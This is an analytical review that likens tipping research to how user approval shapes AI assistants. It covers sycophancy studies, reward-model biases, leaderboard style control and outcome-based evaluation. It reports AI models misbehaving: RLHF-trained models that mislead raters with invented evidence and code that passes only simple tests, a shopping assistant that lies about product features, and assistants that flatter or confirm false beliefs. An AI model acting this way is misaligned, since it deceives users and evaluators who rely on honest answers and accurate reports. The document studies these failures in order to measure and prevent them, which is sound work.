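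Other owners went back to tips for different reasons. The restaurateur Thad Vogler did so in San Francisco after ten months because too many staff were leaving. Joe's Crab Shack, a national chain, began a no-tipping trial at 18 outlets in August 2015, lost 8 to 10 per cent of customers at 14 of them, and ended the trial at most of the outlets the following May. The law firm Foster Garvey reported both cases.

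### What happened to the ratings

The trial at Joe's also let researchers compare ratings under the two systems. In *The Effects of Tipping on Consumers' Satisfaction with Restaurants*, Lynn (2018) found that online ratings of the dining experience were reliably higher under tipping. *A within-restaurant analysis of changes in customer satisfaction* (Lynn and Brewster, 2018) followed restaurants as they introduced service-inclusive prices or automatic charges. Later researchers cite it among the studies in which customers reacted badly.

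Comparing a restaurant's reviews before and after it ends tipping avoids the differences in cooking and location between restaurants, but it can't separate the effect of ending tipping from the effects of the changes that come with it. With service included, a $20 main course may become a $24 one, and a reviewer who complains of poor value may be reacting to the menu price. People may also write reviews because they dislike the policy.

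The evidence from cruise ships is mixed. In 2015, Lynn and Robert Kwortnik found that cruise passengers rated their experience more highly under voluntary tipping. But *Tipping policy effects on customer satisfaction* (Lynn and Kwortnik, 2020) found no reliable effect on passengers' ratings of the cruise or its staff when Royal Caribbean abandoned tipping on 1 March 2013.

One explanation is that ratings fall only where people expect to tip, and tipping is less established on cruises than in American restaurants. This is plausible, but it was devised to reconcile existing results. A fairer test would be to predict which businesses will lose ratings when they end tipping, based on how customary tips are in each. The evidence suggests that ending tips usually lowers satisfaction in American restaurants, but not everywhere.

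### The same service with a lower rating

A fall in ratings could mean that servers stopped trying or that customers missed the pleasure of tipping. Karabas and Joireman (2020), in *The Role of Blocked Gratitude in Non-Voluntary Tipping*, tested whether the payment system alone could lower the rating. They asked people online to imagine a restaurant dinner with friends. Within each comparison, everyone read the same description of the service, but some chose a tip while others paid an automatic one.

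The first experiment, with 200 people, included both good service and bad service, in which a rude server brought the wrong soup. The second, with 206 people, described only good or excellent service and mentioned the tipping policy before the meal. Participants gave ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Average rating | Voluntary tip | Automatic tip |
|---|---|---|
| Service, first experiment | 4.48 | 3.89 |
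| Service, second experiment | 6.04 | 5.46 |
| Positive feelings, second experiment | 5.54 | 4.62 |
| Likelihood of returning, second experiment | 5.79 | 5.11 |

The automatic tip lowered the service rating by about 0.6 points each time, although the imagined server had done the same work. In the second experiment, telling people that the service was excellent raised the rating by only 0.23 points, less than half the effect of the automatic tip.

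Karabas and Joireman had expected people to object to automatic tips mainly when service was bad, because they couldn't punish the server. But people objected at least as much when service was good. Those who felt less able to reward the server reported fewer positive feelings, which in turn were linked to less willingness to return. The researchers call this "blocked gratitude". Losing the ability to punish did not explain the result.

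Cost doesn't seem to be the reason either, because people assumed an automatic tip would be no larger than the one they usually left. But the evidence that these feelings make people reluctant to return is weaker than the evidence that the payment system does. The researchers assigned the payment system at random and only measured the feelings afterwards, so something else, such as a sense of being controlled, could have produced both the feelings and the reluctance. The dinners were also imaginary.

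These experiments show that ratings can fall even when service doesn't get worse, but servers at Joe's may have made less effort. Karabas and Joireman cite a 2009 study by Kwortnik and colleagues as evidence that staff are less motivated, and serve less well, without voluntary tips. Tips follow service only weakly, so I would expect the lost incentive to be small, but online ratings can't show whether service got worse. The chain could have tested this by sending mystery shoppers to the same outlets before and after the change.

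### What the parallel supports

Being unable to express gratitude can't explain the protests over GPT-4o, because ChatGPT's users never lost their thumbs-up button. They were unhappy about losing a manner they liked, which again raises the question of whether their unhappiness showed that the answers had become worse.

The answers had improved on several measures that don't depend on users' approval. Using a fact-checking model, OpenAI found that the share of factual claims containing errors was 26 per cent lower for the standard GPT-5 than for GPT-4o. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the non-profit organisation Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. Much of the protest was therefore probably about losing something users enjoyed, but perhaps not all of it, since some paying users wanted GPT-4o for creative work, which neither check covered.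 GPT-5 was also a new model, so the comparison can't show what removing sycophancy alone would do.

Diners may enjoy being generous, and losing that pleasure when a restaurant ends tipping can still matter. Someone who used GPT-4o for company also lost something they valued when GPT-5 replaced it, even if GPT-5 gave them better advice. Restaurant and chatbot owners lose money when customers leave, whatever the reason.

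Removing a flawed reward doesn't supply a better one. When OpenAI withdrew HH, it went back to GG, which was also sycophantic. The reported rates of sycophancy fell only after OpenAI built a measure of it and trained against it. A restaurant that stops taking tips also needs another way to tell which servers are good. Customer surveys may mislead it just after the change, when diners rate the same service lower because of how they paid.

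A developer who makes an assistant less flattering should therefore expect some users to rate it lower, and needs to decide before launch which other results would justify keeping the change. For medical questions, that could be the share of answers doctors judge safe. If that share rises while thumbs-ups fall, the developer has a reason to keep the new version. OpenAI's user trial in April 2025 could not have provided such a reason.

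## Testing manner while the content stays the same

OpenAI's user trial in April 2025 compared one whole model with another. The new version could have won because its answers were warmer, longer or better informed, and users' ratings couldn't show which. Tipping researchers avoid this problem by changing one thing at a time, as Rodrigue did by having servers toss a coin to decide whether to thank each customer by name.

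A developer can do the same with an assistant by writing a second version of an answer that differs only in warmth, praise, length or formatting, then showing each user one of the two versions at random. If the second version gets more approval than luck can explain, the change in manner caused the increase.

### Running the experiment

This kind of experiment can be easier to control with an assistant than in a restaurant, because a server may change more than the one gesture being tested, while a written answer stays the same. The hard part is writing the second version, because a warm rewrite can unintentionally soften a correction. Someone who knows the subject should therefore list the claims in both versions and check that they match.

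Each person should see only one version. If people see both, "Great question!" stands out as the only difference, and they may mark down flattery they would otherwise have enjoyed.

The sample size needed depends on how the researcher collects approval. If reactions are as rare as Meta's hearts, the researcher would need roughly 800,000 messages per version to tell a 10 per cent rise from chance. If volunteers rate every answer they read, about 120 people per version are enough to detect a rise in thumbs-ups from 60 to 72 per cent. But volunteers who have to react may have different tastes from the few users who react unprompted.

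### An example with four answers

The experiment also needs an outcome measure to find out whether a manner helps users as well as pleasing them. The experiment should include wrong answers, since a pleasant manner may matter most when the content is bad. Researchers can add errors deliberately, as Wu and Aji did in *Style Over Substance* to study how crowd workers, experts and language models judge flawed answers.

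Suppose 4,000 volunteers each get a practice spreadsheet with a wrong total and ask an assistant what the problem is. The correct answer is that some of the numbers are stored as text, and the wrong answer is that the formula uses the wrong range. Each answer has a plain version and an ingratiating version that adds praise for the volunteer's eye for detail. Every volunteer reads one of the four versions, gives it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and then tries to fix the spreadsheet. The numbers in this example are invented.

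| Answer | Thumbs-up | Spreadsheet fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 60% | 80% |
| Correct, ingratiating | 72% | 80% |
| Wrong, plain | 40% | 15% |
| Wrong, ingratiating | 58% | 9% |

The ingratiating manner raises approval by 12 points when the answer is correct and by 18 when it is wrong, an average of 15. It does not change success when the answer is correct and lowers it by 6 points when the answer is wrong, an average drop of 3. In this story, volunteers who enjoyed the wrong answer were slower to doubt it.

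Being correct adds 20 points of approval in the plain versions and 14 in the ingratiating ones, an average of 17. It raises success by 65 and 71 points respectively, an average of 68. Manner therefore affects approval almost as much as correctness does, although only correctness helps anyone fix the spreadsheet. The wrong but ingratiating answer gets a thumbs-up 58 per cent of the time and the correct but plain one 60 per cent, so a developer who looked only at thumbs-ups could hardly tell them apart.

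The experiment lets a developer measure whether a manner is tip-seeking, meaning that it raises user approval without improving task success. Praise fits that definition here, but it might not in a different task. If encouragement leads discouraged pupils to solve more of their algebra problems, it raises both measures and is part of the help.

Showing that a manner does not help takes a large experiment. If 1,000 volunteers saw each answer and the measured average effect on success was −3 points, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −5 to −1 points, which rules out a benefit. With 50 volunteers per answer, the same result would be compatible with a gain of up to 7 points.

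Real effects of manner may be much smaller than these. In Cheng and colleagues' quarrel experiment, a friendly tone made no significant difference to ratings.

### Changing one feature at a time for reward models

During training, approval usually comes from a reward model, which researchers can test without waiting for user feedback. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models and three general language models used as graders. It examined five features of answers: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy, and vagueness, defined as making many general claims instead of a few specific ones.

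For each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o answer 100 questions. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to add the feature, and rewrote that version to remove it. Rewriting tends to change small things besides the intended feature, so the researchers compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original answer.

Three people also chose between the two versions of each answer, and the majority vote served as the human preference. The reward models disagreed with that preference in 39.4 per cent of comparisons. On vagueness and jargon they disagreed more than half the time, which is no better than chance.

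The gap between models and people varied a good deal by feature. Reward models chose the longer version 60.1 per cent of the time, while people chose it 33.7 per cent of the time. They chose the version with more jargon 47.5 per cent of the time, compared with only 20.9 per cent for people. People also preferred lists, so the models' strong preference for structure (89.5 per cent) was hardly a bias when compared with people's choices. The reward models favoured sycophancy slightly less than people did, but the three graders chose it much more often, 75 to 85 per cent of the time compared with about 50 per cent for people.

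The preferences may come partly from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs where only one answer was structured, annotators picked the structured one 65.5 per cent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 per cent. A reward model can learn such a feature as a shortcut, even if annotators preferred those answers for other reasons. Across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +.36 for a reward model and −.12 for people. On average, then, people slightly disliked the features the model rewarded. This matters more than the difference in strength, which Bharadwaj and colleagues describe as the features being nearly three times more predictive of the models' choices.

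The human votes on sycophancy are a weak standard, though. The study scores three matching votes as 1 and a two-to-one split as two thirds. Three people tossing coins would average 75 per cent on that scale, and the raters averaged 74 per cent on the sycophancy pairs. The comparison is rough because raters could vote for a tie, but they seem to have had little shared preference for the reward models to match.

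The raters were also paid to judge replies to somebody else's question. One question asked whether modern art is "just lazy compared to classical techniques", and a rater with no opinion on this has little reason to enjoy a reply that agrees with the asker. The study shows that graders like flattery more than such raters do, but it can't show how much the person who asked would have liked it.

### Correcting the reward model

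To correct the reward models, the researchers looked for training pairs in which neither answer had the feature. They had GPT-4o add it to the answer people had rejected and left the preferred answer unchanged. Training on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature then taught the reward model not to score a bad answer higher because it contained jargon, for instance.

The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and their scores on a standard test barely changed. Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 23 and 17 points. The 3-point fall for length could easily be chance. Disagreement rose by about 4 points for sycophancy and 5 for structure. These rises could also be chance, but the researchers suspect that the training overcorrected. Before the training, the models had not favoured either feature more than people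 did, and the training made them favour both less.

The answer with the added feature always loses in these pairs, so a reward model trained on them is likely to learn to penalise the feature rather than ignore it. Adding pairs in which a flattering answer wins because it is correct might prevent this.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Randomised tests need new answers, but a leaderboard already has a great many votes on answers that differ in every way at once. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the research group behind Chatbot Arena tried to separate style from substance in those votes. The Arena ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula, and style control adds a term s for the difference in style between the two answers:

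P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − s))

s = 0.249 × length + 0.031 × lists + 0.024 × headers + 0.019 × bold text

Here a and b are the models' scores, and each style measure is the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values, then rescaled. Dividing by the sum makes 20 extra words count for much more in a 40-word answer than in a 520-word one. The models' scores and the four style weights are the values that together best fit the votes.

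Length has by far the largest weight. If the rescaling sets the typical difference in each feature to 1, as is usual, then when two models are equally good, an answer that is longer by the typical difference wins 56 per cent of the time. An answer with more lists, again by the typical difference, wins 51 per cent of the time. When LMSYS left length out, the weight on lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because long answers contain more lists, so the weight on lists then included part of the effect of length.

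Several models changed places once the formula accounted for style.

| Model | Rank on all prompts | Rank on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (OpenAI) | 1, unchanged | 1, unchanged |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 6 to 4 | 2 to 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 6, unchanged | 4 to 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 16 to 10 | 14 to 7 |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 6 to 11 | 4 to 11 |
| Grok-2 mini (xAI) | 6 to 18 | 5 to 13 |

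The two models that fell furthest were smaller versions of a company's main model. One explanation is that a small model can learn to format answers like a large one more easily than it learns what the large one knows.

Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, after noticing that recent models in the Arena had become more expressive. Scale AI reports in its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* that its rival leaderboard makes similar adjustments and also corrects for how long each answer takes to load.

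### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, and one version reached second place in the Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had labelled that version experimental, but many users assumed it was the model they could download. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the Arena version gave longer answers full of emojis, while the public one was more concise.

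The Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could see the difference. It said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to change its rules (quoted in Willison, 2025). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said on a podcast that the released version ranked lower because it had no such tuning (Willison, 2025).

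The episode suggests that a company can gain a good deal of approval by adjusting a model's manner, but nobody outside Meta knows what else differed between the two versions. Meta could have isolated the effect of manner by rewriting the public model's answers in the experimental model's style and entering both the original and rewritten answers.

### The Arena's current rules

The leaderboard is now called Arena. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a company that wants an early score to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the released model differs, Arena removes it until it can be retested. A score based on pre-release votes is preliminary until enough new votes come in.

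The rules would now catch a repeat of the Llama 4 episode, but companies may still test several private variants and release whichever they like. New votes after the release correct for a variant that won by luck, but not for one that won because voters liked its manner, since new voters will like it too. A critical paper estimated that companies can gain 100 points or more on the Arena's scale by choosing among private variants, but Arena rejects that estimate.

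System prompts were another possible loophole. An April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let companies choose a system prompt for their model, which they could easily use to request a friendlier manner. The current policy neither mentions nor forbids this option.

Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. The *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that the adjustments need regular revision. In August 2025 Arena went back to the ordinary formula as the default for search, because style affected search votes differently. In May 2026 it added terms for two more biases in votes from ongoing chats. People favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the one the user had just been talking to.

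### When the control removes real quality

Style control adjusts for length whether the extra words are padding or useful explanation. Suppose model A shows its working, which makes its answers longer by a typical amount, and it beats model B in 60 per cent of votes. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60 per cent win rate is a lead of about 0.41. Style control attributes 0.25 of that to length and leaves 0.16, a win rate of only 54 per cent. If voters preferred A for its working, the adjustment has wrongly removed more than half of its lead.

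LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives a similar example. To address it, LMSYS planned randomised trials of length and formatting, which would show how an extra hundred words affect user approval when they add no information.

Style control can also fail to correct for a tip-seeking style. The four measures count words and formatting marks, so they don't adjust for the votes a short reply wins by opening with a compliment and agreeing with the user's mistake. Adding a measure of positive tone only partly helps, since people may also write more positively when they have a good answer.

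Rewriting has a related weakness, because manner and content are hard to separate. In one of Bharadwaj and colleagues' examples, an answer about exercise that is meant to be only longer also adds advice to exercise for at least 30 minutes a day. To make answers sycophantic, they told GPT-4o to validate the user's perspective, which changes the content as well as the tone if that perspective is wrong. A researcher who wants to test praise alone should add a compliment and leave the verdict unchanged.

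Using a language model to judge the versions saves money but introduces the judge's biases, such as the three graders' preference for sycophancy. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025) found that such judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of how well models behave. An automatic grader therefore needs to be tested in the same way as an assistant, by showing it pairs that differ in one feature and checking whether its choices change.

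### Teaching a model to resist too much

A developer who finds that an assistant gives in too easily may train it to keep its answers when users object. But an assistant that never changes its answer would be as bad as a waiter who refuses to take back even a dish with a hair in it. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured both problems.

In their test, the model first answers a question. If the answer is right, the user suggests a wrong one and asks "Are you sure?" If it is wrong, the user supplies a note with evidence for the right answer. A good model keeps its answer in the first case and changes it in the second.

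The researchers tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Before any extra training, Llama 3.1 gave up 70.5 per cent of its correct answers under pressure and corrected 60.7 per cent of its wrong ones when given evidence. All four models were less likely to update when the same note was worded as the user's own claim ("I think...").

Next they trained each model on examples of keeping a correct answer under pressure. After this training, Llama 3.1 gave in 32.9 percentage points less often on a set of fact-checking questions. But it also accepted valid corrections less often, by 53.7 points when the note was a neutral reference and 48.9 when it was the user's claim, so a developer who measured only how often it gave in would have thought the training succeeded.

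The training did not always make models worse at accepting corrections. On questions about obscure people and works, it reduced Llama 3.1's yielding by 41.9 points and made the model about 10 points better at accepting corrections. Ma and colleagues found a trade-off between firmness and accepting corrections on three of the four question sets for every model except Alibaba's Qwen3, which the training did not make firmer. Some of the declines they counted were small, such as 3 points, and may be due to chance.

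Training on both skills together worked better for some models. After this training, Llama 3.1 gave in 26.4 points less often on the fact-checking questions and lost none of its ability to update. But for every model, there was at least one question set where the two skills did not improve together. The researchers found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviours, which may explain why it is hard to change one alone. The models were small, so larger assistants might separate the two more easily.

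A test of sycophancy therefore needs cases in which the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader allows for such cases, and Ma and colleagues' second turn also checks whether the model will give up its own mistake.

### Whether anyone asked the users

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, criticise sycophancy tests for a different reason. The word "sycophancy" implies an attempt to win someone's favour, but none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceived the model's behaviour. Most gave the model an invented user, a misleading hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", and counted how often its answer changed. A model might change its answer after a challenge just because it was unsure. Batzner and colleagues suggest that researchers who don't ask people how they perceive the behaviour use a more modest term, such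 as "agreeableness bias".

The criticism was fair for the studies reviewed, but Sun and Wang, Cheng and colleagues, and Surge AI have since asked people what they thought of such replies. People's perceptions aren't a sufficient test either, because people easily miss quiet agreement.

Users' perception of answers and the answers' correctness are best measured separately, on the same answers. If an assistant says "Brilliant plan!" about a good plan, users may call it flattery even though a fact-checker would find nothing wrong. If it calmly agrees that someone can stop taking an antibiotic once they feel better, the user may find the reply balanced and helpful, and only a doctor or pharmacist would object.

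## Judging by results and by people who were not served

Another way to separate help from approval is to have an outside expert judge the answer, which doesn't require two versions of it. A pharmacist, for example, can spot bad advice about an antibiotic because she knows the subject and has no stake in the conversation. An evaluator can also ask the user again after the advice has had its effect, or measure the effect directly.

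### Mystery shoppers and their weaknesses

Mystery shoppers pose as ordinary customers. According to the trade magazine Restaurant Hospitality, they check the speed of service, the greeting, cleanliness and whether staff follow the rules on alcohol. Tips can't measure that last item, because underage customers won't tip more for being refused alcohol. Some shoppers are specialists, such as the tourism professionals and academics who secretly assessed 311 restaurants in Istanbul for *Assessment of service quality in a la carte restaurants* (2025).

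The method has several weaknesses. Staff may recognise the shopper. A checklist favours things that are easy to tick, such as whether the server gave her name. Shoppers also differ in how strict they are. An owner can check for these differences by comparing shoppers' scores with their personal traits. *Assessing the impact of mystery client traits on service evaluation* (Brito and Rambocas, 2016) did this for 144 shoppers who made 355 visits to computer and electronics stores.

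The biggest problem is usually the small number of visits. Suppose a restaurant's score typically varies by 10 points from one visit to the next. The owner would need about 32 visits to each branch to tell one that averages 90 from one that averages 85. At one visit a month, that would take nearly three years. This is one reason not to give much weight to the lack of a link between shoppers' scores and tips.

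Three ways of testing an AI assistant roughly resemble mystery shopping. An expert can try the assistant and judge its answers. OpenAI's expert testers did this before the April 2025 update, and some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. A tester can follow a script, such as stating a false belief and objecting twice when the assistant corrects it. A grader who already knows the right answer can compare the assistant's answer with it.

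Testing an AI assistant is much cheaper than testing service in a restaurant, since a developer can run one script a thousand times in an afternoon. But experts are expensive, and a scripted tester, who doesn't need the help, may not notice that an answer would be useless in practice. A grader with an answer key can only judge questions that somebody has already answered.

### Raters who could not check the answer

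Judges who weren't served can still be fooled if they don't have the answer or enough time to find it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed this with two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another that wrote short programs.

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other learned from votes in Chatbot Arena. For programming they had too few human judgements, so they rewarded any program that passed its two simplest tests. This reasonably approximated how the raters worked, since they typically checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own.

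Then 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students judged work the models had produced before and after training, without knowing which was which. They earned more for correct judgements. The readers had three minutes per question, and the student programmers had ten.

| | Reading, reward from similar judgements | Reading, reward from Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
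| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after | 41.0% and 65.1% | 46.7% and 70.2% | 29.6% and 47.9% |
| Raters' mistakes overall, before and after | 42.9% and 58.5% | 40.8% and 48.2% | 31.3% and 45.7% |

The models' work was hardly more correct after training. Raters on the reading task chose between two answers, and with the first reward they ended up doing worse than chance.

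The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less when it was wrong. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the raters' own tests but failed others. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so carelessness doesn't explain their mistakes.

The time limit probably explains much of this. The passages were nearly 4,000 words long, which takes most people about 15 minutes to read. Raters with three minutes had to rely on the argument, and training had improved the argument. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for correct answers, it answered correctly more often and misled raters far less often.

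These models are very weak by today's standards, and the tasks were chosen because they are hard to check quickly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a later paper, supports the general point in a narrower case by showing how training can magnify a slight bias in the ratings. Better models may make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones could be harder to find. Hours of an assistant's work also give the rater far more to check than a short program does.

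### Asking again after the consequences

A diner tips before finding out whether the oysters were safe. Users also rate most advice before acting on it, so an assistant can earn a good rating by raising false hopes. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried moving the rating to after the outcome.

Real outcomes take time to appear, and letting people suffer bad ones to produce training data would be wrong, so the researchers simulated them. The assistant advises a simulated user, who makes a decision. A language model then predicts the consequences, and a simulated judge sees them before choosing which of two assistants served the user better. The rest of the training is unchanged.

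The simulation can be fairly crude. If the judge has to guess the outcome, the assistant can earn a higher reward by making that guess more optimistic. If a separate model supplies the outcome without seeing what the assistant said, the model's errors make the reward noisier, but the assistant can't improve the outcome by exaggerating.

The main test was a shopping task. The assistant could see the features and prices of three products, while the user could see only some of this information and had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues scored the user's actual benefit as follows:

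- −1 for buying a product that did not meet the requirement
- 0 for buying nothing
- the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, for buying a suitable one

Someone who paid $1,250 when a suitable television was available for $1,000 would therefore score 0.8.

An assistant trained on immediate ratings learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. For one small model trained this way, simulated satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the actual benefit fell to −0.71. When the model was trained on ratings given with hindsight, satisfaction was only 0.41 but the benefit was 0.18. The benefit was still 0.12 when the researchers replaced the simulator with a much weaker model.

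Then 200 people each shopped with one of two assistants. Participants rated the service, learned whether the product they had bought met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
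| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The difference between the two assistants' first ratings is well within chance, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have thought the assistants equally good. For the assistant trained on immediate ratings, people's first impressions did not correlate significantly with how well they did.

Shopping suits this method unusually well because a product's features, such as a television's 8K resolution, are matters of fact. Liang and colleagues accept that one simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold in several stages. They don't test the danger that the simulator shares the assistant's mistaken beliefs. If both wrongly treat two drugs as safe together, the simulated patient recovers and the bad advice earns a reward.

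Ratings given in hindsight can also miss lost opportunities. In the experiment with people, those who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating. If an assistant had wrongly told them that no product was suitable, that rating would not have reflected the mistake. The booking assistant in Williams and colleagues' simulations, which talked travellers out of their trips, is a similar case.

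### Developers who felt faster

People can misjudge help even after seeing the result. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed real tasks from software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each of the 246 tasks.

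The developers expected AI to cut their task times by 24 per cent, and after the study they believed it had cut them by 20 per cent. The tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI. The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 39 per cent, but even 2 per cent is far from what the developers believed. They timed themselves, so the measure was not wholly independent of them, but timing a task as it is done is easier than estimating afterwards how long it would have taken without AI.

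That result describes tools from early 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time tasks took by 18 per cent for the returning developers and 4 per cent for the new ones, but a small slowdown remains possible for both groups.

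METR thinks the real gain was larger than the trial measured, because the trial lost the people and tasks most likely to show it. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. So people's opinions of a tool can distort a trial that doesn't measure opinion, because people won't give up a tool they like.

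METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this by giving everyone AI. Participants were randomly assigned one of two models and had eight hours to make the same program run faster. The study measured the program's running time, which does not depend on how productive participants felt. Those with the newer model, Claude Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

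The wording of a question can matter as much as who answers it. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) asked how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed but 1.4 to 2 times for value. One possible reason is that people use AI for quick, low-value jobs they would otherwise have skipped.

An outcome measure can have the same fault if it counts activity, such as lines of code, because it can record the gains and miss the problems. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which developers with AI tools wrote much more code, but their releases of new software didn't keep pace. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites data on 22,000 developers whose individual gains persisted while review times, bugs and incidents grew several times faster.

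### Students who learned more but were no more satisfied

People's opinions can also fail to reflect a real benefit. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors designed AI aids, such as practice tutors and simulated clients, for their own classes. About 7,200 students took part. The researchers randomly chose which classes would start immediately and which would start a term later, then compared the results with those from earlier years.

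Scores in exams without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move an average student past about 63 per cent of their classmates. Satisfaction in the course evaluations fell by 0.11, which could easily be chance. Its likely range, from −0.31 to 0.10, excludes a rise as large as the one in exam scores. A university that judged the aids by course evaluations would have seen no reason to keep them.

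In a separate survey of students who had the aids, 16 times as many said the aids improved the course as said the aids made it worse. Only 41 per cent of those students answered, and there was no comparison group. But the contrast with the course evaluations suggests that people can like a feature without liking the whole service any better.

Smaller comparisons also find that satisfaction and learning do not always match. In *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (2026), students were more satisfied with feedback from AI than from educators, but learned about the same amount. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026), which draws on 10,000 student submissions, found that most measures of the teaching quality of an AI tutor's feedback were weakly or inconsistently related to how helpful students found it.

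Where learning can be tested, researchers can judge tutoring without relying on students' satisfaction. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and compared their scores on practice papers for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains.

### Harm that users approve of

Outcomes are harder to measure when people discuss their private lives with an assistant. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that might weaken users' control over their own lives. They had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, without people reading them. A conversation counted if it could leave the user with false beliefs, or if the user handed moral judgements or personal decisions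 to the assistant.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. But about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind.

The researchers also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-ups than average. When there were signs that harm had already happened, users who had adopted a false belief still approved more than average, but users who had acted or made judgements against their own values approved much less. Some of the latter regretted sending messages that the assistant had drafted, writing "It wasn't me."

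The second group's ratings are low partly because the researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify that group. The first group's high ratings are more informative. Showing people the consequences helps only if they recognise them as consequences, and someone who now believes that the neighbours are spying on them may be grateful to the assistant that confirmed that belief.

This doesn't prove that users prefer harmful answers. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a better conversation. People who give ratings may also differ from those who don't.

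Sharma and colleagues then tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over, and used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each. This barely changed the share of bad answers. The reward model was therefore less dangerous than raw thumbs-ups might be, but it gave little protection.

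### Choosing a measure for each kind of help

A tax calculation, advice on changing jobs and a conversation after a funeral need different measures. The protocol below lists, for each kind of help, a measure that should count for more than immediate approval.

| Kind of help | Main measure | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that someone can check | Hidden tests or an answer key | Expensive to build, cheap to repeat | Problems that the tests don't cover |
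| Advice whose results come late | What happened to people randomly given different versions | Months of work and many participants | People who drop out, and effects nobody recorded |
| Emotional support | The user's own report some time later, plus an outside rater's check | Follow-up, trained readers and privacy safeguards | Users who don't know they were misled |

For checkable answers, the developer should keep some tests out of training, because Wen and colleagues' programming model learned to satisfy simple tests without writing more correct programs. The hidden tests should include awkward cases and questions where the user is wrong. METR warns in its survey report that results on fixed tests often look better than performance in real use, so it is also worth giving an expert enough time to check a few ordinary tasks properly.

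When results take time to appear, the developer should decide in advance what counts as success, such as a tenant getting the deposit back. In the meantime, experts can judge the advice, and simulated outcomes can help the developer choose between early versions of the assistant. Neither should replace following up to learn the actual result, because an expert may not foresee what people will do with the advice and a simulator may be wrong about the world.

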